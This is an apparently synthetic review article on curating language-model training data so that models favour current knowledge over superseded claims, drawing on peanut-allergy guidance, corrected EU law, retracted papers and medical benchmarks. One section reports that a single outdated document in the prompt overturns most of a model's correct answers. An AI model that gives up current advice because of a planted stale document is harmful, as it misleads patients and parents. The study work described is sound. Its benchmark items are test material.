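# Curating training data so that language models prefer current knowledge to superseded claims

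## Superseded claims and the proposal to curate them away

A large language model is a program that writes by predicting, piece by piece, how a text is likely to continue. It learns to do this in pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, from a training corpus of documents that people wrote over several decades and that can run to trillions of words. Some of those documents contain superseded claims, which specialists once accepted or an official body once published, and which later evidence or an official correction has replaced. An old claim has often had longer to spread than its replacement, so the corpus may contain far more copies of it, and the model may repeat it when somebody asks.

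Curation means choosing, removing, weighting, ordering, labelling or rewriting documents before training. Developers already curate heavily, mainly to raise their models' scores on tests of general ability. They might also curate to make a model prefer the current consensus, which here means what most qualified specialists, or the bodies that speak for them, accept at a stated date.

### How developers assemble a training corpus

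The raw material for training is mostly web pages, and for open corpora those pages come mostly from Common Crawl, a free public archive built by a crawler, a program that fetches pages automatically. Paris et al. (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, point out that no later filter can recover a page the crawler never fetched. A revised guideline that the crawler missed will therefore be absent from the data, however carefully a developer curates the rest.

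*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's technical report on an open model, gives the whole recipe with counts, so the later steps are easiest to follow there. Its web pipeline closely follows the one Li, Fang and colleagues built for *DataComp-LM* (2024), a public testbed for comparing training sets.

The first step is text extraction, in which software strips out the page's code, menus and formatting and keeps the readable text. The publication date is often lost here, because many sites store it in the page's code and Resiliparse, the fast extraction tool behind both pipelines, does not recover it reliably. *CORTEX* (2026) describes a pipeline with a step that keeps such metadata, and lists four well-known web corpora as lacking that step: C4, FineWeb, DCLM and Nemotron-CC.

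Simple rules then remove spam, pages of extreme length, pages full of symbols or internal repetition, and (for Olmo 3) pages not in English. Deduplication removes copies. Together, these two steps reduced Olmo 3's 252.6 billion documents to 9.7 billion. But deduplication compares wording, so it doesn't remove a hundred parenting articles that each give the same obsolete advice in different words. From each cluster of near-identical documents, the developers kept the one with the latest crawl date, which is the day the crawler collected the page and may be years after the text was written. If one site hosts a regulation as first printed and another hosts a corrected version that differs by one word, this rule could keep the uncorrected version because the crawler visited it last.

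The next step is a quality filter, a rule or classifier that scores documents and keeps those above a threshold. Li and colleagues compared several kinds by training models of 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. The best filter was a very simple classifier trained to recognise text resembling two collections of good answers, one of them from a forum where people explain things in plain terms. Olmo 3's developers used the same two collections and added chat conversations. Nothing in that training teaches a classifier to separate current claims from obsolete ones, so a clear 2003 article on keeping peanuts away from babies may well score as high as a clear 2018 article on feeding peanuts early.

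The last step is mixing, in which the developer decides how much of the training each source and topic gets. The developer can also weight documents at this stage, by showing some to the model more often than others or counting them more heavily. Olmo 3's developers trained many tiny models on different mixtures, used the results to predict the best one, and repeated the highest-scoring web pages up to seven times. The final mix held 5.93 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of a word), about three quarters of them from web pages. The web pages run to December 2024, but the copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2023, 21 months earlier. Because sources can end at different times, a single date only approximates a model's knowledge cutoff, the point after which its corpus holds little or no text.

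Pretraining then runs through the mix token by token, and one full pass is called an epoch. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the token that did come next more probable. It minimises the sum over all positions *t* of −log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), where x_t is the token at position *t* and p is the probability the model gave it. The formula doesn't account for whether a text is true or when it was written, so a model tends to reproduce what its training text repeats, though not always in simple proportion to the number of repetitions.

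### Four kinds of outdated statement

Some statements go out of date because the world changes. A 2015 article that names the sitting prime minister was right when it was written and is still good evidence about 2015. Most early tests of outdated knowledge in language models concerned encyclopaedic facts of this sort, as *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) notes before turning to medicine.

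In medicine, claims are usually superseded because the evidence changes, while the effects of the treatment stay the same. Vladika and colleagues collected systematic reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews all the studies on a question and updates its reviews as new studies appear. The verdict had changed for 512 of the 1,535 questions with more than one review. In 2011 the reviewers could not say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, and by 2019 they thought the drugs might help a little. Many of the other changes are similarly mild. For 237 of the 512 questions, the outdated verdict was that there was not enough information. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) sorts 1,709 revised recommendations into 12 forms of change, so supersession includes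 a good deal besides flat reversal.

Official texts can also contain errors. The French version of a 2002 EU directive required certain records to be kept for "at least one year", but the corrected text has "at least two years". *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) gives this example and also covers internet standards, including one that lists a message option as number 51 instead of 53. The EU's correction notice, a corrigendum, gives the correct wording but leaves the original publication in place. The wrong version therefore remains an official document, and a reader who checks an answer against it will find the error confirmed. Gracia also includes retracted scientific papers, but they fit less well because a retraction notice names a fault without supplying a replacement, and the claim itself may be sound if the fault is plagiarism or duplicate publication.

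Other claims are popular beliefs that specialists never held. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) quotes GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, answering that humans use 10% of their brains and that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck.

The definition of a superseded claim covers overturned scientific claims and corrected official texts. It excludes an old statement that names a former prime minister as the current one, because no evidence refuted it, and the belief that breaking a mirror brings bad luck, because that was never the consensus. Reliable dates on documents would solve most of the problem with office holders, and deleting the old articles would only destroy history. Dates don't help with the mirror superstition, which was no truer in 1950, so the obvious remedy is better sources.

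An official correction helps the curator by providing the exact old and new wordings, issued by the body with authority over the text. Choosing reputable sources does not help, however, because the error is in the most reputable source. An overturned scientific claim seldom comes with such a pair of wordings. It circulates in many paraphrases, some with conditions attached and some without, and somebody has to judge when the evidence became strong enough to count it as overturned.

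### The peanut example

Advice on feeding peanuts to infants went through every stage of this process, and each stage can be dated. British guidelines of 1998 recommended excluding allergenic foods from the diets of infants at high risk of allergy. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) advised, in a statement called *Hypoallergenic infant formulas*, that such infants should get no dairy products until the age of one, no eggs until two, and no peanuts, other nuts or fish until three. The statement's abstract does not mention peanuts. A table in *What are the beliefs of pediatricians and dietitians regarding complementary food introduction* lists the 2000 advice beside the advice that replaced it, with a note that the AAP presented no evidence for those ages.

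The AAP replaced the statement in January 2008 with *Effects of early nutritional interventions on the development of atopic disease*. The new report found no convincing evidence that waiting beyond four to six months protected infants, but it did not recommend starting early.

The evidence for starting early came from the LEAP (Learning Early about Peanut Allergy) trial, which Du Toit, Roberts and colleagues reported in *Randomized Trial of Peanut Consumption in Infants at Risk for Peanut Allergy* (2015). They had noticed that peanut allergy was ten times as common among Jewish children in Britain, who rarely ate peanut in their first year, as among Israeli children of similar ancestry, who usually did. They randomly assigned 640 infants aged four to eleven months with severe eczema, egg allergy or both to eat peanut regularly or to avoid it until the age of five. Among the 530 analysed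 who had shown no skin reaction to peanut at the start, 13.7% of those who avoided peanut and 1.9% of those who ate it were allergic at five. Among the 98 with a small initial reaction, the figures were 35.3% and 10.6%. The trial ran at a single site and the families knew which group they were in, but the researchers determined whether 617 of the children were allergic by feeding them peanut under supervision, which limited how much parents' expectations could affect the result.

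In response, the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases convened an expert panel. *Addendum guidelines for the prevention of peanut allergy in the United States* (Togias, Cooper and colleagues, 2017) recommends peanut-containing food as early as four to six months for infants with severe eczema or egg allergy, with allergy testing strongly considered first. It recommends starting at around six months for infants with milder eczema, and whenever suits their age and the family's habits for the rest. In 2019 the American Academy of Pediatrics replaced its 2008 guidance with a report that supports early introduction. In October 2025 researchers at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia reported that the share of children in their records with diagnosed peanut allergy had fallen from 0.79% in the years before the new guidelines to 0.45% in the years after the addendum. This before-and-after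 comparison is much weaker evidence than the trial, but it is consistent with the trial's result.

Removing the old advice from a corpus would be difficult. Du Toit and colleagues and Togias and colleagues both restate the old recommendation to explain what changed, so a filter that deletes every document containing it would also delete the correction. Retellings can also change the advice. *Assessment of Pediatrician Awareness and Implementation of the Addendum Guidelines* summarises the 2000 advice as a delay until age three, without the restriction to high-risk infants. Avoidance also remains correct for some children, since the 2017 panel recommends strict peanut avoidance for a child who reacts to a supervised feeding. The consensus also went through an intermediate stage. Someone describing it accurately in 2010 would have written that there was insufficient evidence for delay, but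 nothing about the benefits of an early start.

### From *Truthful AI* to the present

Evans and colleagues gave an early, clear statement of the idea that developers should curate training text for truth. They argued that GPT-3 repeats common falsehoods because it is good at imitating human writing, so a larger model trained the same way would still repeat them. They called the argument speculative. One remedy they proposed was to change the training text, which they expected to cost more than careful prompting or a little extra training on a small dataset. Developers could filter existing texts and write new ones, perhaps giving more weight to textbooks, academic papers, legal texts and discussions by scientists. They could include texts annotated for truthfulness, such as social media posts that users have flagged as false. They could also add material such as maps, sensor readings and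 databases that helps ground statements as true or false.

None of those proposals mentions dates, and giving more weight to respectable sources can promote superseded claims. The AAP's 2000 statement appeared in *Pediatrics*, a medical journal, and the EU directive with the wrong retention period is a legal text, so a developer who upweights journals and legislation upweights both. Evans and colleagues did worry that a fixed arbiter of truth would entrench the beliefs of its day, and they wanted methods of judging truth that do not rely heavily on precedent. The peanut case supports their concern, because a filter built in 2005 to enforce paediatric consensus might well have treated the hypothesis behind LEAP as misinformation.

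Since then, developers have used these tools largely for other purposes. Li and colleagues tested curation in a controlled experiment, with a fixed training recipe and 416 baseline runs, but they judged filters by average scores on a set of general tests. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports pretraining on historical text, selected by date to keep later knowledge out. *Data Darwinism Part I* (2026) has a model rewrite scientific documents to make them better training material, with instructions to preserve the meaning of all theories and experimental results. A copy of the 2000 statement rewritten under that rule would still tell parents to wait three years, and would explain the reasons more clearly.

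Research on outdated answers has focused mostly on fixes applied after pretraining. Vladika and colleagues suggest retrieving current documents when a question is asked, editing or erasing what a trained model has stored, and continual learning. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) tests erasure, and illustrates the need for it with a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model that still answers confidently from an invalidated finding. Gracia instead proposes adding a field to each document in the corpus that points to the corrigendum, erratum or retraction notice, so that dataset builders can drop, replace or flag the text. The official bodies already publish their corrections, most of them in machine-readable form. Gracia did not train a model on data labelled in this way.

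Six operations are open to a developer who has found the old peanut advice in a corpus:

- Drop the documents that give it.
- Weight them down, or weight the 2017 guideline up, so that the model meets the newer advice more often.
- Date every document with a date stamp, a date in or before the text that the model reads during training (one form of metadata conditioning, which can also supply the source).
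- Order the corpus so that the model reads older text first and newer text last, or give a finished model continued pretraining, which is further next-token training on newer text.
- Label the old advice with a note that a later guideline has replaced it.
- Rewrite the documents so that they give the current advice, or present the old advice as history.

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) proposes that any such scheme should have to beat cheaper ways of selecting data at the same total cost, including the cost of discovering what to select. For superseded claims, discovery may be the largest cost, because somebody has to identify the claims and locate them among billions of documents before a developer can apply any of the targeted operations.

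## How much superseded text is in training data, and how often models repeat it

Officially corrected text is the easiest kind of superseded text to count, because a program can search a corpus for the old and new wording. In October 2026 Gracia did this for EU law, internet standards and retracted papers in four public datasets, then asked five models about some of the corrected passages. Researchers who study overturned scientific claims mostly question the models without searching the corpus.

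### Corrected errors in public datasets

Gracia's highest figure is for EurlexResources, a collection of EU acts in the legal training corpus MultiLegalPile. Gracia took corrections that apply to a single language version (French, Italian or English) and looked up each passage in the collection's copy of the act. The search distinguished the old wording from the new in 2,082 cases, and the collection contained the error in 1,989 of them (95.5%). The first version of the search rule failed its accuracy check, with 24 of 30 cases right. Gracia changed the rule after reading the failures, and the new version was right in all 30 cases of a fresh sample.

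The figure is that high mostly because the collectors stored each act as first published. Gracia found no correction notices in three files holding 337,204 documents. Many of the errors are harmless. In a random sample of 100 corrections, 46 were serious because they changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a provision. Gracia calls scope the most debatable class, and excluding it leaves 20. Of the 46, 21 concerned acts still in force.

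Copies of these errors are much rarer on the open web. In the French and Italian pages of FineWeb-2, a large web corpus, Gracia confirmed copies of 124 out of 1,764 errors (7.0%), or about 116 after a further check. This is a minimum, because an attempt to measure the actual rate failed its accuracy check twice. For 113 of the 124, the copy was on a non-EU site, so fixing the official pages would not remove it.

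Gracia searched a sample of about 1/150 of the English FineWeb corpus for 2,321 verified errors in internet standards. The sample contained 60 of them on pages crawled more than a month after someone reported the error. The corrected wording also appeared on a page crawled after the report for only two of the 60. The count of 60 falls to two if the delay is measured from the last change to the correction record instead of from the report, mostly because a migration in 2019 updated many of the records.

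The largest absolute number comes from peS2o, a corpus of scientific papers. Gracia matched it by title and year against 38,422 papers retracted before December 2022, and estimates that it contains about 12,200 of them, including nearly half of those in health and biology. The matching rule failed its first check, but Gracia kept it and measured its precision, finding that 145 of 150 matches were correct. For 115 of those 145 papers (79%), nothing in the corpus mentions the retraction.

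Not all of those 12,200 papers were retracted because their findings were wrong. Errors or unreliable results appear as a reason in 27% of the retraction notices, plagiarism in 11% and duplicate publication in 10%. Newer works still cite retracted papers. In a separate random sample of 397, 212 had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction. Gracia's attempt to check how the citing papers used them also failed, because publishers' sites blocked much of the reading. Of the 24 citations that Gracia could confirm, none mentioned the retraction and 15 relied on the results.

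### What five models answered about the corrected passages

Gracia wrote 59 questions whose answers differ between the published and the corrected text, and asked five models, ranging from Mistral 7B to the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, to answer them without any documents. Of the 295 answers, 167 matched neither version, 70 matched the corrected text, 57 matched the error, and in one the model said it did not know. The headline figure of 45% is the share of errors among the 127 answers that matched either version, and the share among all answers is 19%.

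A model that had learned neither version and picked one at random would give the error about 50% of the time, so a rate of 45% is weak evidence that models have learned the errors. The uncertainty is also wide, from 31% to 60% after accounting for all five models answering the same questions. The error rate was 53% on corrections of scope and 32% on the rest. Larger models did not do visibly better. All five models gave the error on three questions. On one, about plastics that touch food, they answered that a certain laboratory test is optional, as the regulation first stated, but the corrected text makes it mandatory. The models may have agreed because they learned the old text, or only because it is the easier guess.

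Gracia then showed the same models both wordings and asked which one applies. Without labels, they chose the corrected wording 53% of the time, and naming the act made no difference. They chose mostly by position. The four larger models answered "B" in 82 to 95% of cases, and when Gracia swapped the order, they stayed with the same wording in only 44 of 236 pairs. In the last version of the test, Gracia labelled each wording either "original text" with the date of the act or "corrigendum" with the date of the correction. The four larger models then picked the corrected wording 99 to 100% of the time, and Mistral 7B picked it 65% of the time.

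The labelled test is easy because the label almost gives away the answer. Still, it shows that the larger models lacked only the information about which version applies, and used it when the prompt included it. A label in the training text might not work as well, because the model would have to connect it with the passage and recall both later.

The audit found errors in the data and in the answers, but no link between them. Gracia tested for a link by comparing a legal language model trained on MultiLegalPile with the general model it started from. The test used 1,602 pairs of erroneous and correct wordings and measured which wording each model assigned the higher probability. Gracia predicted that the legal model would rate the error as more probable at least 5 percentage points more often than the general model. The legal model did so in 53.0% of pairs and the general model in 54.6%, a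 difference that chance could easily produce. Both are older-style models that fill in missing words, so the result may not apply to chatbots.

Gracia registered every step in advance and published the failures, including six failed accuracy checks and several wrong predictions, but for three of the steps the public timestamp came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results. A single AI model, Anthropic's Claude, did all the reading and classifying, wrote the questions and judged the answers. Gracia had planned for a lawyer to review the severity classes, but used ChatGPT and Gemini instead, and both could see Claude's classifications. The only human reviewer was a law student, who looked at the published examples and a few other items. Gracia is also a co-founder of Loxyn, a company that develops the measuring tool used in the audit and has filed patent applications. The counts of errors in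 datasets are the most reliable results, since anyone can repeat the search on the same public files. The severity classes and the 45% figure depend much more on Claude's judgement.

### Medical questions whose answers changed

Vladika and colleagues made two sets of questions from Cochrane's reviews. MedRevQA has 16,501 questions, and MedChangeQA has the 512 whose verdict had changed. A small OpenAI model turned each review's objective into a question and its conclusion into one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information. Two annotators, one of them a physician, then checked and corrected all 512 changed verdicts by hand. Answering from memory, eight models released between 2023 and early 2025 chose the outdated verdict in 32.0% to 40.6% of cases.

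Random guessing among the three verdicts would pick the outdated one a third of the time. Most of the models picked it only slightly more often than that, and two picked it less often.

The team also scored each model against both the latest verdicts and the outdated ones, and took the difference as a sign of how current its knowledge is. They used F1, averaged over the three types of verdict. For "supported", F1 combines precision (the share of questions the model marked "supported" that have that verdict) with recall (the share of questions with that verdict that the model marked "supported"). Llama 3.3 scored 7.4 points higher against the latest verdicts, and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 4.8 points higher against the outdated ones.

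Vladika and colleagues acknowledge that this is an imperfect proxy, because a model can reach the outdated verdict by misreading the question or reasoning badly. The uneven mix of verdicts is another problem. "Supported" is the latest verdict for 221 questions and the outdated one for 152, while "not enough information" is the latest for 160 and the outdated one for 237. Without using medical knowledge, a program that always answered "supported" would therefore score 4.8 points in favour of current knowledge, and one that always answered "not enough information" would score 5.2 points against it. Seven of the eight models score between those two values. The models' written explanations are better evidence, and they often cited reviews a decade old. In the large number of explanations the team read, reliance on outdated sources was the most common reason for a wrong verdict.

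Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, used revised clinical guidelines instead of reviews. Their test, TempoMed-Bench, has 721 multiple-choice questions, each based on one difference between an older and a newer guideline from the same organisation. The options are the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". A language model extracted the differences and wrote the questions, and the team asked the models each question with the options in three different orders. The table gives results for five of the 14 models, in per cent. The last column is calculated from the others, and unreadable answers make up the rest of each row.

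| Model | Current | Outdated | Other wrong answer | "I don't know" | Outdated, among answers giving either version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71 | 15 | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71 | 17 | 3 | 0 | 19 |
| GPT-4o | 45 | 8 | 2 | 37 | 14 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 58 | 23 | 15 | 5 | 29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55 | 25 | 14 | 6 | 32 |

Here the models chose the outdated answer more often than other wrong answers. Each question has one outdated option and two other wrong ones, and GPT-5 chose the outdated option about five times as often as the other two combined. Even the small models chose it more often than the other two combined.

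Accuracy fell gradually as the guidelines got newer, with no sudden drop at the models' knowledge cutoffs. Vladika and colleagues saw a similar decline, with lower average scores on questions from after 2016 than on those from any earlier year. Both teams suspect this is because older guidance appears more often in the training text.

Guan and colleagues also asked the models what the older guideline had recommended, by changing the year named in the question. Accuracy dropped to between 25% and 54% of its level on current guidance. In another test, they took guidelines with exactly two versions and asked, for every year from 2000 to 2026, whether the model agreed with the old statement and with the new one. A model should switch from the old statement to the new one in the year the advice changed. GPT-5 did so in 3.6% of cases, and its answers changed irregularly from year to year in 78%.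 In 13%, it agreed with the new advice for every year, including years before anyone had issued it. (The percentages imply only 55 cases, so they are rough.) A model can therefore favour current guidance without identifying it as recent, and such a model would misinterpret an old medical record.

Giving the models search tools did not always help. The team tried two research agents, ToolUniverse and Biomni, with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. Scores changed by −3 to +14 percentage points, with the largest gain on questions about historical guidance. The best result on current guidance came from GPT-5 with ToolUniverse, which raised its score from 79.7% to 85.3%, while Biomni lowered it to 76.6%. In one failure that the team examined, the agent found the right guideline but then also retrieved web pages that conflicted with it.

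### Whether models know which papers were retracted

*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open models, without internet access, on 161 retracted papers that had drawn a great deal of attention online. All the papers had been retracted at least nine months before the models' knowledge cutoffs, so the retraction notices might have been in the training data. When given each paper's title and abstract and asked whether it had been retracted, GPT OSS 120B identified 18% of the papers as retracted, Gemma 3 27B identified 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B identified 12%.

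The models had learned something about which papers were retracted. All three identified the same 14 retracted papers, where chance would produce less than one such agreement. In a comparison set of 34,070 sound articles, they made only 28 false claims of retraction when given titles and abstracts. But the reasons they gave for real retractions were often wrong. Many of the "not retracted" answers also explained that the supplied text contained no sign of a retraction, which suggests that the models relied on the abstract instead of what they had learned in training. A differently worded question might have led them to identify more retracted papers.

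Consumer chatbots, some of which can search the web, do better but still often fail. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Hammer, 2026) describes a mid-2025 test of nine free tools on 15 retracted papers, with five questions about each paper. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight papers. Three tools made specifically for research did not answer all five correctly for any paper. When asked for an overview of a topic, each tool included the retracted paper without a warning in two to eight of the 15 cases.

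Chatbots asked to identify retracted papers can also flag valid ones. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes an experiment in which Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references. The list included 100 papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with a record number of retractions, and half of these papers were still valid. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers but only about 4.5% of papers by other people called J. Boldt, so they had apparently learned that Joachim Boldt has many retractions but not which of his papers were retracted.

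### Results on newer models

Newer models make fewer of these mistakes when they answer from memory. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) covers 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy, each with dated official sources. The models answered in their own words. On 33 medical reversals from well before the models' training, nearly all of the 12 models in the main comparison scored close to 100%. On 87 recent ones, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the current answer 61% of the time, GPT-4o 76%, Claude Opus 4.5 87% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 89%. The recent questions may also be inherently harder, and the models had little chance to learn some of the changes, which came close to the end of training. GPT-5.5, tested separately, answered 92 to 100% of the questions correctly.

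When Ahmed and colleagues put one outdated document in the prompt, GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of the 83 medical answers it had got right. In two smaller models, Llama and Qwen, an outdated document overturned 30% and 37% of correct answers, and adding an instruction to follow the document raised this to 66% and 75%. So a model that recalls current guidance well can still repeat superseded advice if a search tool retrieves an outdated page.

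The same team tested separately the effects of a text's date and of a statement that the text had been replaced, which Gracia's labels had combined. They gave models an old recommendation and changed only the date on which the question was supposedly asked, so that the advice was valid in one version and obsolete in the other. Qwen 2.5 72B switched to the current answer in 6 of 50 cases, and in all 50 when the prompt also said when the old advice stopped applying. Llama 3.1 70B behaved similarly. The effect in Gracia's test therefore probably also came mostly from the explicit statement that the text had been replaced.

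Zeng and colleagues set a harder task for 14 models, which are among the newest in this research. They gave each model the old recommendation and the evidence from the updated guideline, and asked for a revised recommendation. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases but included every clinically important part of it in only 77.9%. For Qwen3 4B, which the team studied in detail, 41.5% of answers were incomplete but only 5.9% kept superseded advice. Answers kept the old advice most often where a guideline had changed the strength of a recommendation or the group of patients it covers. Two clinicians who assessed 300 of the answers found a similar gap between recognising a change and applying it in full.

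### How to measure a preference for current knowledge

GPT-4o's results on three of these tests show how much depends on the test. It gave the outdated verdict on 39% of the Cochrane questions, chose the outdated option on 8% of the guideline questions, and gave the current answer on 76% of the recent medical reversals. The Cochrane questions have no option to abstain. A model that is unsure may well choose "Not enough information", which is a claim about the evidence and often counts as an outdated answer. On the guideline questions, GPT-4o could say that it did not know, and it did so 37% of the time.

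Reporting two numbers therefore helps. If a model gives C current answers and O outdated ones to N questions, C/(C+O) measures how strongly it prefers the current version, and (C+O)/N measures how often it gives either one. On the guideline questions, these are 82% and 86% for GPT-5, and 86% and 53% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o thus prefers current guidance at least as strongly as GPT-5 does, but answers less often. For the five models in Gracia's audit combined, the numbers are 55% and 43%.

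The wording of the question also matters. Guan and colleagues name the guideline and its year, which specifies the version they want. People asking about their child's diet seldom do this, so a test of everyday use should leave the year out, and a separate test of historical recall should include it. Free-text answers come closest to real use but have to be graded. The automatic judge that Ahmed and colleagues used agreed with human labels on 185 of 200 answers, which is accurate enough to detect large differences between models but not small ones.

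Better curation could help with an outdated answer only if the fact changed before the model's knowledge cutoff. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) separates changes before the cutoff from changes after it for coaches, company owners and heads of government. Llama 2, whose cutoff the paper puts at September 2022, named Wolf as the governor of Pennsylvania in 2024. Wolf was still in office at the cutoff, so the training data could not have shown that he had been replaced. The model also named Tuchel as the coach of the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, although he had left before the cutoff and newer text was already available. A test of curation should leave out claims that changed after the cutoff, or report them separately.

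Answer keys also go out of date. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) had experts check MedGUIDE, a 2025 test based on American cancer guidelines. The experts found that 92.2% of its liver cancer questions still agreed with the latest guideline, but only 43.8% of its lung cancer questions did. The team then trained a 4-billion-parameter model further on current guidelines. The most successful version's accuracy on lung cancer rose from 44.8% to 58.4% on a new test with a current key but fell from 32.7% to 23.2% on MedGUIDE, so a developer relying on MedGUIDE would have rejected the better model.

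Recent models may also give superseded answers to the lung cancer questions. GPT-5.4 scored 82.1% on them. If only 43.8% of the answer key is current, at least 38% of GPT-5.4's answers matched key entries that no longer agree with the guideline. This could mean that a strong 2026 model retains superseded knowledge, but it could also be an artefact if the current recommendation is missing from the options or GPT-5.4 saw the test in training.

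A good test also needs questions about comparable claims that never changed, to separate outdated knowledge from ignorance, and Gracia included none. To measure the effect of curation, a developer would have to train two models on corpora that differ only in how they treat superseded claims, then ask both the same questions. Gracia's comparison of the legal model with its general parent is a rough version of that experiment, and it found no effect.

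## Why repeated claims win in training, and when they do not

The medical researchers suspected that models repeat older guidance because it appears more often in the training text. A few lines of algebra show why pretraining might have this effect. Real models don't follow the algebra exactly, though, and repetition helps some kinds of false or outdated claims more than others.

### Frequency matching

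Suppose that many training documents contain the same opening words about when to give a baby peanuts. A share *q* of them continue with the old answer and the rest with the new one. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to the old answer, which leaves 1 − *p* for the new one. The model's average loss at that point in the text, known as the cross-entropy, is

L(*p*) = −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*).

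The slope of this curve is −*q*/*p* + (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which equals zero only at *p* = *q*. The curve bends upwards everywhere between 0 and 1, so the loss is lowest at *p* = *q*. Training therefore pushes the model towards frequency matching, which means giving each competing answer a probability equal to its share of the training examples. *LLM Biases* (2026) proves the same result for any number of answers. But this result is a property of the training objective, and *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) points out that such a property guarantees nothing about how a trained model behaves on new material.

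When *q* = 0.9, the loss (using natural logarithms) is lowest, at 0.325, if the model gives the old answer a probability of 0.9. It rises to 0.693 at a probability of 0.5 and to 0.470 at 0.99. A model that correctly favoured the new answer, and gave the old one a probability of 0.1, would have a loss of 2.08, more than six times the minimum. Further training on the same documents would push it back towards the old answer.

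The answer a user sees also depends on how the program picks from these probabilities. If it draws at random in proportion to them, the old answer comes up nine times in ten. Many programs sharpen the probabilities first. A temperature of 0.5, a common setting, squares them and rescales, which raises 90% to 98.8%. A program that always outputs the most likely answer gives the old one every time, whether its share of the data is 90% or 55%, and never gives it at 45%. Changing *q* by curation may therefore have no visible effect until the share crosses 50%.

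When there are more than two answers, the old one can win without a majority. Suppose 40% of the documents give the old answer, age three, and the other 60% are split evenly between three versions of the new advice. The old answer is then the most likely one, although most documents disagree with it. This could well happen with peanuts, because the 2017 guidelines give different advice for three groups of infants, and a short article may mention only one of them.

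One experiment fits the simplest case, in which two answers appear equally often. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) further trained four models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on short biographies of invented people. For 1,000 of these people, the data contained two biographies that differed only in the person's university or employer. All four models spread their probability over competing answers when trained on both biographies, while copies trained on only one settled on a single answer. The result doesn't establish that the split was even.

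The further training that chat models receive after pretraining can move them away from frequency matching without making them more accurate. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) tested models on prompts where numbers in the text determine how likely each option should be. The chat versions put too much probability on one option, and their entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread, was 42 to 55% of the ideal value. The correct probabilities in these tests came from the prompt rather than the training data, but if the same thing happens with memorised facts, a chat model will give the majority answer more often than that answer's share of the documents would suggest, even when its answers are sampled at random.

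### Imitative falsehoods and model size

The worry that training rewards false answers goes back to *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a test of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The paper distinguishes two reasons for a model's false answers. The model may have failed to learn the pattern in its training data, as when GPT-3 multiplied 1,241 by 123 and got 14,812, and a larger model should do better. Or the model may give a false answer because people often write it, which the paper calls an imitative falsehood. Larger models predict their training text more accurately, so Lin, Hilton and Evans expected them to produce more imitative falsehoods.

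Their results matched the prediction. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered with a description of how glass reflects light, and the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. The largest model in another family, GPT-Neo/J, was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. The best model overall was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human with internet access. However, the low score was partly due to how the questions were chosen. Lin and colleagues tested their first batch on the largest GPT-3 model and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more using what they had learned.

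The finding about size hasn't held up for larger and newer models. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that scores on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA rise with general ability, with a correlation of 81.2% among chat models and 69.7% among base models, which have only been through pretraining. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) reconciles the two results. In 14 model families, truthfulness fell as reasoning scores rose among the small models, but rose with them among the large ones. The size at which this changed differed by family. In two families trained on more heavily curated data, Phi and Gemma, truthfulness didn't fall at any size tested. Curation may be the reason, but these families differ from the others in more than their data.

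Higher scores may also overstate the improvement. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice version by using patterns in the answer options, without seeing the questions. The test's creators have since released a new version. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) instead gave the model obviously true and false claims as examples in the prompt, then had it judge surprising truths and common misconceptions. The model's ability to tell what is true from what merely sounds true went up and down during pretraining instead of improving steadily.

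Most of TruthfulQA's questions concern popular myths that specialists never accepted, so it provides little direct evidence about superseded claims. It does show an exception to the simple prediction that a model which learns its data better will repeat more of the errors in it. One likely reason is that the share *q* isn't a single number.

### How context changes the relevant share

The derivation holds separately for each context the model can tell apart. Suppose 1,000 documents discuss when to introduce peanuts, and 900 give the old advice. Suppose also that 100 of the 1,000 mention the LEAP trial, and 90 of those give the new advice. The old advice then appears in only 10% of the documents that mention LEAP, but in 98.9% of the rest (890 of 900). A model that learns this distinction will give the new advice to someone who asks about LEAP. A parent who has never heard of the trial will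 get the old advice, with more confidence than the overall figure of 90% would suggest.

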